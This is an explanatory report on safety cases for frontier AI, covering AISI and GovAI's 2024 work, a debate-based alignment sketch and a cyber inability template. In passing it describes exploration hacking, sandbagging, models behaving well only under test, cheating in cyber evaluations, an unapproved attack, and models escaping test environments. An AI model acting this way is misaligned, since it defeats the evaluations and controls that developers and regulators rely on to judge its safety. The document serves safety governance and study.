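# Safety cases for frontier AI: the 2024 work of the UK AI Security Institute and GovAI

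## What a safety case is and what AISI set out to do in 2024

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator will not license them without one. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and GovAI began to work out what a safety case would have to contain for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

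The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, which set it up in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. AISI tests models before their release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. Its recommendations on safety cases are therefore advisory. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that studies AI policy.

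AISI and GovAI published three works on safety cases in under three months. *Safety cases at AISI*, by AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, set out a research agenda on 23 August. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues at GovAI (2024), explained the method to developers and regulators. In November, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans and colleagues (2024), outlined an argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyber attacks.

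### Claims, arguments and evidence

Irving takes his definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as an argument, supported by a body of evidence, that "provides a compelling, comprehensible, and valid ..." for one application in one environment. Buhl and colleagues also cite the ministry but write "safe enough", and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write "acceptably safe". The qualifier improves the definition because nobody can show that a system carries no risk, so an honest developer has to state how much risk it accepts. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask for an estimate that the probability of catastrophe stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%, throughout deployment. The restriction to one environment also matters, because a case for a model behind a monitored interface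 does not apply to the same model once anyone can download it.

Buhl and colleagues explain that companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by showing that they had followed set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that this gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases grew out of this criticism, and they require the reviewer to presume a system unsafe until the company has argued otherwise. The practice has spread to defence, aerospace and, more recently, self-driving cars. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. Most practitioners think they do, but some critics object that a weak case, badly reviewed, gives false assurance.

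The writer of a safety case has to make a claim about the outcome and explain why the evidence is sufficient to support it. AI developers already publish test results, often at length, but a table of scores is not a safety case because it leaves readers to decide whether the scores are good enough and whether the tests measured the right thing. A checklist of good practices is not a safety case either, because a company can complete every item and still release something dangerous.

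Suppose a parent claims that a treehouse is safe for three children on a dry day. The evidence is that four adults stood on the platform and it held. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that four adults weigh more than three children, so a platform that holds the adults will hold the children. Writing the argument down makes its weak points easy to find. For example, the adults only stood still, but children jump. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. A child could also fall off a strong platform, so the parent needs a second, narrower claim about the railing (a sub-claim), and a side-claim that collapse and falling are the only dangers worth worrying about.

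The word "argument" has two meanings in this literature, which can confuse anyone who reads the 2024 papers together. In Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation for drawing safety cases as diagrams, an argument is the justification that links one claim to whatever supports it. The comparison of weights is one argument, and the railing needs another. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), another standard notation, the argument is the whole hierarchy of claims, from "the treehouse is safe" down to the last sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues follow the GSN usage, while the cyber template uses CAE.

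As for what could go into such a hierarchy when the system is an AI, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types, and the GovAI paper took over their scheme:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
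- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. An inability argument no longer works once the model is capable enough to do the harm, and a control argument fails once the model or its users can get around the safeguards. Deference comes last because it first requires a trustworthiness argument for the adviser. Nobody yet knows how to make the later arguments well. Clymer and colleagues rated example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

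### Irving's agenda

Irving wrote that the models of August 2024 lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so an inability argument based on capability tests was enough. Once a model could cause such harm, its developer would need a different argument. In 2024 nobody could make one that met the standard of a full safety case, because every method of measuring or reducing the risk from very capable systems depended on open scientific questions.

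AISI therefore planned to write safety case sketches, which work through the claims and evidence for one safety method in detail, with guesses in place of any evidence that does not exist yet. Irving wants the detail even if it requires guessing. For instance, a sketch about confining a model should specify where the model runs, what mechanisms confine it, and whether the people trying to defeat those mechanisms may refine their attacks over many attempts. Critics can find the flaws in an argument that specific. However, a sketch fits only one imagined system. A template, which has blanks for a developer to fill in, covers more systems in less depth, and Irving expected a combination of the two to work best.

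He did not want AISI to write everything itself. It was to act as a hub: do its own research on how to structure safety cases, bring together companies, civil society groups and research labs, and look for faults in sketches. AISI had already started work with two frontier developers, whom Irving does not name. Among its other partners were Apollo Research, on evaluations that look inside a model, and GovAI, on types of evidence. There was some appetite for the results. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its outline of policies for highly capable models, and one of Google DeepMind's mitigation levels called for a safety case that a red team had checked. (A red team is a group that a developer or evaluator asks to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

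Irving expects a safety case to combine several kinds of evidence. Experiments, conceptual arguments and mathematics can all bear on why a safety method should work. Facts about people and institutions also count, including where the developer deploys the system, what harm could follow and how the company is organised. A developer can also present negative evidence, meaning that it looked for danger and found none.

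If a red team fails to break a safeguard, the safeguard may be strong, or the team may have lacked skill or motivation. Irving therefore asks for a positive argument that the attackers were capable enough and had a real incentive to succeed. This requirement adds work, because each failed attack cited in a safety case needs its own supporting argument.

Irving acknowledges that researchers agree on little. They dispute whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and whether people can keep supervising models stronger than themselves with the help of other AI systems (scalable oversight), which researchers can so far test only approximately. Some think only mathematical proof will make advanced AI safe enough, though most frontier developers do not work that way and it is unclear whether proofs can work for frontier models. Others think progress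 might level off before models become dangerous, which would make work on safety cases premature. Irving treats these disagreements as a reason to start, since a published sketch gives each side something specific to criticise.

Two of those disputes look different now. Progress did not level off. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. On subversion, it reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in October it examined why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had approved. These findings make it hard to keep treating the worry about subversion as hypothetical, but they don't settle the dispute, because cheating on a test is different from resisting one's overseers.

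Irving's last item is a doubt about the method itself. He accepts that CAE and GSN offer a standard way to set out arguments that are incomplete, or that have a clear structure only near the top, but he is not sure how much of this structure suits AI. Whatever the notation, he expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results. That seems right, because a diagram can reveal a missing safeguard, but people still have to find out what the safeguards must withstand.

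### What AISI did next

In February 2025, AISI made the general case for the method to developers in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues). The paper argued that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers and can support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which 16 companies promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing risk. A developer can use a safety case to show that a particular system meets the framework's conditions.

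Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, the post that accompanied the paper, that safety cases are for now most useful inside companies. If somebody posts a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) on social media, the company's response team could check whether the safety case accounted for such an attack and decide whether the existing safeguards are still enough. They also listed basic questions they couldn't yet answer, including how to word the top-level claim, which notation suits frontier AI and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Nearly six months after the agenda, they still thought nobody could write a full and correct safety case.

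The agenda's most ambitious product was *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025), which Irving co-wrote. It addresses trustworthiness, which it calls alignment. The paper considers a model slightly better than humans that works as a researcher inside an AI company. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by producing false results that the staff cannot catch.

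Debate is a way of training such a model to be honest, and honesty here simply means giving correct answers. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge or a model that simulates one decides who is right, and the training process rewards them accordingly. The hope is that lying loses, because an equally capable opponent can point out the lie. In the version that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues have in mind, one debater breaks its answer into sub-claims and the other assigns a probability to each. Their safety case then needs four claims, in this order:

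1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by adopting a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past a higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

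The first claim has a major gap because a model might avoid trying a winning line of argument during training so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. To rule it out, the developer needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not passing up substantial rewards. The sketch includes half a dozen ideas for getting this evidence, along with an acknowledgement that nobody yet knows how to do it.

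Nobody can check the second claim directly, because people who could verify every answer would not need debate. The sketch instead uses an imaginary computation called M, which would spell out every possible argument and counterargument and put each branch before a judge. M would take far too much computing power to run. But if debate arrives at nearly the same answers as M, and answers close to M's are mostly true, then debate's answers are mostly true as well. For this argument to hold, a debater must not be able to win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find, the judges must not be systematically wrong, and M's results must not flip when its inputs change slightly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues left the evidence box for the last condition empty in their diagram. The experiments so far are only mildly encouraging. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters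 had information that the judges lacked, but this has not carried over to debates without that advantage.

Claims three and four work together. During deployment, the developer puts every answer the system gives through a debate and retrains the system every *k* steps. If ρ is a bound on the harm any single decision can do, then ρ*k* is roughly the damage possible before a correction arrives. A setting counts as low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall over *T* steps, compared with a fully aligned system, can then be kept to the order of ρ*k*√*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per step shrinks over time.

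To keep the stakes low, the sketch places the research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works on a question for a fixed period, say 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues treat any remaining error as if the model had chosen it to do the most harm. But the argument does not cover settings where a handful of mistakes could be disastrous, and they do not think anyone can make a strong case from the sketch with current techniques. The sketch still succeeds as part of Irving's programme, because researchers who want to help can see exactly which parts of the argument are missing.

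It is less clear how central safety cases remain to AISI. As of April 2026, the safety-cases category of its blog held three posts, the last from February 2025, although AISI had published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse under another heading in May 2025. On 12 October 2026, AISI set out its current priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. In the opening statement of aims, it discusses "technical practices and controls" that could later inform formal standards and disclaims any wish to mandate requirements, but does not mention safety cases. This may be only a change of vocabulary, since a developer could still present such practices within a safety case.

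OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Most of the work since 2024 had concerned deployment, but Irving's definition also covered training, since it referred to a system being safe "within a particular training or deployment context".

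## How GovAI breaks a safety case into four components

Buhl and colleagues wrote their October 2024 paper for people who would have to write or judge safety cases for AI models. They divide a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, and the objectives define "safe enough".

Buhl and colleagues' running example is an imaginary model similar to those companies were releasing in 2024. It has a trillion parameters. Its developer trained it on web text, using 10²⁶ computing operations, and then fine-tuned it on human feedback. Anyone with a free account can use it through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers without providing a copy of the model. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a real case with this structure would be sound, even for a model of that generation.

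### Scope and objectives

In the scope, the developer describes the model, its safeguards and who will have access to it. The developer also lists which later changes the case covers and which would require a new case. The scope also includes any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that some safeguard resists jailbreaks, or a use that the case excludes. If the case excludes medical diagnosis, for instance, the developer may have to explain how it will stop people from using the model for that. The reviewer checks whether the assumptions are reasonable.

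In the example, the developer includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and for some further training. The model has to be safe even with those gains, and the developer must write a new case once gains exceed the buffer. An unexpectedly good scaffold published in the fourth month could therefore invalidate a case meant to last a year. The arrangement is sensible, but it depends on a forecast of progress, and somebody has to keep testing the model to notice when gains exceed the buffer.

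The scope of a safety case is hard to limit for frontier models because people use them for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one. They suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of a general release.

The objective in the example is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. Other industries often set two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one is acceptable. In between, the operator must take every reasonable precaution so that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An objective can also be a comparison, such as the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. Regulators usually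 set the objective, but if the developer chooses it, the reviewer must also judge that choice.

No developer could confirm the example's number by watching the model run. If such events happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁷ a year, the developer would need to see no events for about 3/λ years, or 30 million years. The developer has to estimate the rate by reasoning about what the model can do and who might misuse it, and the methods for doing this are still new.

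Buhl and colleagues therefore expect early safety cases to have less ambitious objectives. A developer might argue only in qualitative terms that the model poses no unacceptable risk, cover only a few kinds of risk, or use a stand-in for risk, such as a limit on the model's capabilities. They want objectives to become more numerical as risk analysis improves. Their own example already uses a numerical objective, but nothing in its list of evidence would establish a probability of 1 in 10 million.

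### Arguments and evidence

The developer breaks the objective into narrower claims. A reviewer then checks whether those claims together imply that the system meets the objective, and whether the evidence supports each one. Developers can choose to estimate the risk directly, compare the system with another one, or show that they followed accepted guidelines. Buhl and colleagues adapted these three options from European railway regulation.

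The example uses an inability argument. The developer sets "red lines", which are capabilities that would make serious harm possible, and argues that the model does not cross any of them. Five documents support this:

- a report on how the developer identified the risks, with outside verification
- a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines, including the experts' names
- the results of the capability tests, with the script that ran them
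- a report from an external red team
- a forecast of how much the model could improve after release

Each document addresses a different doubt. For example, if the red lines are in the wrong place, even perfect test results wouldn't show that the system is safe. The reviewer must judge how strongly each document supports its claim, and should rerun some of the tests.

Inability arguments come first because developers already have most of what they need for them. Their safety frameworks centre on dangerous capabilities, and Buhl and colleagues think system cards (the reports companies publish alongside new models) arguably contain such arguments already. But researchers disagree about how much capability tests prove, and inability arguments are poorly suited to harms that have little to do with a dangerous capability, such as a malfunction in a critical setting.

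Once models cross the red lines, the developer needs one of the other arguments, and by then mistakes will do more harm. Behavioural tests may also be weaker evidence, because a model could behave well only during tests. Evidence about the model's internal workings might make up for this, but in 2024 even developers did not understand those workings.

OpenAI reached this point on cyber risk in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for "more evidence of alignment". Such evidence supports a trustworthiness argument, which a developer needs once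 it can no longer rely on the model being too weak to cause serious harm.

### Writing, review and updating

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer tests it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Inside a company, Buhl and colleagues would give these jobs to a safety case team, a separate review team and senior management. A regulator may act as both reviewer and decision-maker.

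As a reviewer, an ethics board is more independent than the company's own safety team, but its members may have less time and less experience with the models. Outside organisations could help by supplying evidence, checking a single analysis or reviewing the whole case. One of them could also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the decision-maker does not hear only from the side that wants approval.

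A developer should start work on the safety case before training, because sketching the argument early helps it see which safeguards it will need and keep the right records. After release, the developer checks whether the case's claims are still true. If the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer has to measure the share it refuses in use. The developer should revise the case after a new jailbreak or a major improvement to the model, and review it regularly to catch slower changes.

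All this assumes that the developer can still change or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, anybody can run a copy, so it can't reverse the release even if an updated case shows that the release was a mistake.

### Safety frameworks and fixed rules

Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to do more than show that a developer followed its own safety framework. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only for models that can plan a complex cyber attack. A developer can comply by showing that its model can't do that. For a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why models below that threshold are safe enough to release.

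Recent events support them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in August that its framework was outdated and began to rewrite it. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. By then, proof of compliance with the old framework would have meant little. Yet companies still explain much of their safety practice at company level. In May, OpenAI (2026) published another framework to show how its practices fitted new Californian and EU requirements.

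Buhl and colleagues also compare safety cases with specific rules, under which a regulator tells developers exactly which tests to run or which safeguards to use. The main differences are these:

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who works out what is safe | The regulator, which usually knows less about the system | The developer, which usually knows more |
| New technology | Rules go out of date and are slow to change | Developers can adopt new methods |
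| Public scrutiny | Rules are usually public and clear | Cases may be long, technical and partly secret |
| Consistency | Every developer faces the same test | Much depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Cost to the developer | Often lower, with more legal certainty | Often higher |
| Gaming | Developers can exploit loopholes | A weak case may get past the reviewer |
| Industry influence | Companies can lobby while officials write the rules | Reviewers may do favours or rely too much on companies' expertise |

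Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases were the better approach in some industries but not others. Safety cases suit an industry in which experts don't know which precautions work, rules are hard to change and developers know far more than regulators. They are also easier to justify when the risk is high and the developers are few and rich. Buhl and colleagues thought frontier AI met most of these conditions, though experts disagreed about the level of risk and the number of developers might grow.

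Regulators could still set rules for risks that they understand well. They could also turn the best practices from frontier safety cases into rules for later models of the same capability. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar proposal by Clymer and colleagues, arguing that fixed standards give up the flexibility that justifies safety cases. But that flexibility matters less for models that regulators have had time to understand.

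### False assurance and thin evidence

Critics including Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warn that safety cases can give false assurance. Confirmation bias is another risk, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe may notice the evidence that helps them and miss the rest. The usual cautionary example is the Nimrod review of 2009, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins and colleagues cite it when discussing "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed.

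Buhl and colleagues accept much of this. They say a core lesson from other industries is the need for a capable review body, warn decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have the skills to assess them, and concede that using them may be inadvisable if these problems remain. They still want developers to start writing cases now, because practice will improve the method. This position is consistent, but it faces a serious practical difficulty because a company under pressure to release a model will be tempted to treat a practice document as permission.

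The risk case is meant to counter confirmation bias, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Its inventors had also intended it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, went further in 2025, arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This reply is only partly convincing, because the writer of a safety case still has to conclude that the system is safe.

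Buhl and colleagues note that evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents is hard to get, because disasters are rare and companies that write safety cases take many other precautions too. They cite a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Habli and two colleagues on the shortage of evidence. In the March 2026 critique, Habli and two co-authors defend safety cases and complain that AI researchers are doing them badly.

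### The critique from safety engineering

AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing out that other dangerous industries use them. That justification holds only if researchers also adopt those industries' methods, and Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted too few. AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy, while safety engineers build the case from the first design decisions until the system's retirement. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, in which tests such as those for bird strikes are one step among many.

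The developer would begin with a risk assessment. It lists the events that could cause harm and removes the causes it can. It then makes the remaining events less likely or less severe, and records the risk that is left. A named risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or pay for more work.

Feakins and colleagues use the example of a model that might help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer cannot remove every relevant document from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because such training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. The owner then has to consider the remaining risks, including that training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users. They draw the full argument in Goal Structuring Notation,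 with separate claims for development, deployment and the period after release. The diagram illustrates the structure of such a case, but because they leave the percentages blank, it doesn't show whether the case would work.

The criticism is slightly unfair to the GovAI paper, which does tell developers to start early and keep updating, as Feakins and colleagues briefly acknowledge. But it fits the GovAI example well. None of the five documents records a design choice that made the model safer. This omission matters a great deal for a capable model but hardly matters for an inability argument, since a model too weak to do harm is safe however its developer built it.

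Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of established safety engineering to work poorly for AI systems because they are so unpredictable. Engineers also usually assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, and if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues then turn to the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which lets the risk owner stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they achieve. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because it is hard to see what cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm.

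### What developers and governments have done since

Buhl and colleagues asked developers to write safety cases for their next models, to promise not to deploy later models until a case had passed internal review, and to share the cases with governments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the idea, at least in writing. Feakins and colleagues find safety cases in Anthropic's 2024 framework and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, and Anthropic has also published sketches of three components of a case for more dangerous models.

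OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 go into more detail about procedure, although the company calls full safety cases an aspiration. According to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team writes its safety argument before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. Another employee then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

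OpenAI's process is close to GovAI's, and its dissent report resembles a risk case. OpenAI also addresses part of safety engineers' complaint by starting with training. However, the writer, the critic and the decision-makers all work for the same company. 卜 says that OpenAI's oversight committee and auditors also get access, but does not mention governments.

Internal review may not be enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep to the release schedule. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the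 company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

The company also dismissed Jasmine Wang, a co-leader of its safety cases programme, and two other safety researchers. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Dissent reports are of little use if staff are too afraid to disagree in them.

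Outside review has advanced since 2024. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators.

Governments have moved more slowly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced an inquiry in October, after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had told the committee why they left. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November and lists ten gaps, including pre-release safety evidence, a definition of acceptable risk, independent verification of safety claims, legal powers to obtain access to models, and a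 power to stop. A British regulator that wanted to require safety cases would need nearly all of these, because it would need an objective to judge the case against, evidence to put in it, a reviewer to test it and the authority to refuse.

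## How the cyber template argues that a model is not capable enough

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues took the inability argument that developers usually leave implicit in their test results and spelled it out for cyber attacks. They chose cyber attacks because researchers already understood fairly well how these happen, and inability because it is the simplest argument to make. They call the template a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false for a real model, which would make the conclusion fail too.

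The template is a diagram in CAE notation. C marks a claim, A an argument, E evidence and D a defeater, and an x in place of the last number marks a side-claim. A developer who follows one path from top to bottom makes these claims:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in deployment (C1.1).
2. It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional cyber attacks (C2.1).
3. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, or higher, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure (C3.1).
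4. It stays below a set score on tests of finding vulnerabilities (C4.1) and of exploiting them (C4.2).
5. It stays below those scores in each relevant way of running the tests (C6.1 onwards).
6. It got a particular, low result in one of them (C7.1).

Each claim is narrower and easier to check than the one above it, and most of the steps need a side-claim that the narrower claims leave out nothing important.

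### From all cyber risk to one attacker

C1.1 falls under the objective of a full safety case, which is to show that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues leave that objective out of scope. They also decline to put a number on "unacceptable", because tying test scores to a number would suggest a rigour that doesn't exist. Somebody else has to decide what risk is acceptable, after weighing the model's benefits. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model passes.

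The developer first splits cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones (A1). This is a decomposition, which breaks a claim into claims about its parts. Conventional attacks use well-understood techniques that are currently observed. Novel attacks would use AI capabilities for methods that nobody knows yet. The side-claim (C2.x) is that the two categories cover all attacks, and Goemans and colleagues treat it as true by definition, so it needs no evidence. But their definitions leave out attacks that researchers have described but nobody carries out, perhaps because they take too much labour. Cheap AI labour might make such attacks practical.

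A developer cannot test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks (C2.2) it presents evidence that it monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), that it will revise the safety case if something new appears (E2.2), and that it can take the model offline quickly in an emergency (E2.3). Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm could spread faster than the monitors can react (D2.1), and a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product (D2.2). They leave the remedies to a fuller safety case.

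This part of the template depends on what the company will do after release, so it is not an inability argument. A developer could prove that its model cannot carry out any known kind of attack and still need a reviewer to trust its emergency plans. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot usefully offer E2.3.

The developer then breaks conventional attacks down into risk models (A2), each of which combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. The actors fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, or is a less skilled hacker for hire. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on an attack. The side-claim is that the developer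 has chosen the right risk models (C3.x), and the evidence is risk research by outside authorities or their review of the developer's own work (E3.1). Governments may keep some attack methods secret (D3.1), so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies.

Developers need not test every combination, but they must test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, because a model too weak for those is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. "Easiest" needs some interpretation, since a novice attacking a poorly defended business would have an easier job than a data analyst attacking a power station. Presumably the developer should look for the easiest attack that would do unacceptable harm, which again depends on the undefined threshold.

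The larger problem is that the rule assumes a model that fails easier tasks will also fail harder ones. This assumption holds fairly well for people, but models' abilities are less regular. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

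The template's argument would fail for a model that leaves beginners unable to carry out an attack but has one advanced skill that a competent attacker lacks. GLM-5.2's results show that performance on one kind of cyber task is a poor guide to performance on another, although GLM-5.2 itself does not fit this pattern. A developer should therefore also test some harder risk models, particularly those in which a skilled attacker needs help with only one step.

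### From the attacker to a test score

Evaluators cannot have a data analyst attack a real power station, so the developer uses substitution (A3), which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that people can test. The substitutes are proxy tasks, here two suites of capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, the player has to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. Scoring is easy because the player either finds the flag or doesn't. The discovery tasks range from locating a known flaw using a short description to finding new flaws that existing tools would miss.

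The side-claim (C4.x) is that the tasks and pass marks are adequate, meaning that a model that scores below the pass marks could not give the non-expert dangerous help in reality. The developer breaks this claim into two parts (A4) and has to show that the tasks resemble or predict the steps of a real attack (C5.1) and that the pass marks correspond to real differences in skill (C5.2).

The thresholds come from human baselines. Suppose that on a suite of 20 challenges, non-experts who can only search the internet solve 3 on average and apprentices solve 9. If non-experts solve 7 with the model's help, they do much better than before but still worse than apprentices, so the model passes.

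Experiments are the best evidence for the tasks and thresholds, and developers can also ask experts to estimate how each kind of attacker would score (E5.1 and E5.2). But volunteers in a study may not be as determined as criminals, and Goemans and colleagues concede that a shortage of reliable data on human performance makes an inability case less credible. Evaluators may also have a commercial incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly, though external reviewers can check the choice (D5.1). Even if the evaluators are honest, a total score can hide which tasks the model solved (D5.2). The 7 solved challenges in the example might include 2 that no apprentice could solve, and a reviewer would have to look at individual results to notice this.

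Next, the developer chooses how to run the tests. In a human uplift study, people attempt the tasks with and without the model's help. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, with or without hints from a human overseer. A careful developer may need both, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model. The side-claim (C6.x) is that the chosen setups cover the risk model, and the evidence for it (E6.1) is expert opinion. Goemans and colleagues list no defeater here, although the weak motivation of study participants would be one.

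A second substitution (A6) replaces the claim about what the model can do with a claim about what it scored (C7.1). The evidence is the result and an independent review to rule out errors (E7.1). The cheating that AISI found in its cyber evaluations makes this review harder. If a model finds a flag by a shortcut, the evaluators don't learn whether the model could have found it by hacking.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success conclusively shows that a model has a capability, so tests establish a lower bound. An inability argument needs an upper bound, and a failed test provides one only if the evaluators got the best performance they could out of the model (side-claim C7.x).

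### Whether the evaluators tried hard enough

The developer splits C7.x into two claims, each ruling out one reason for a misleadingly low score (A7). The first reason is ordinary under-elicitation (C8.1), where the evaluators put in less effort than a real attacker would. The second is sandbagging (C8.2), where the model underperforms on purpose.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. For a data analyst with $1,000, sensible prompts and common tools may be enough. For a nation state, the evaluators should use the best methods available, including fine-tuning and purpose-built scaffolding, and keep refining them on practice tasks until performance stops improving much. The developer documents this work for independent reviewers and can cite external guidelines and audits (E8.1). It also follows public leaderboards and technical communities for new techniques (E8.2) and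 shows that it tried fine-tuning (E8.3).

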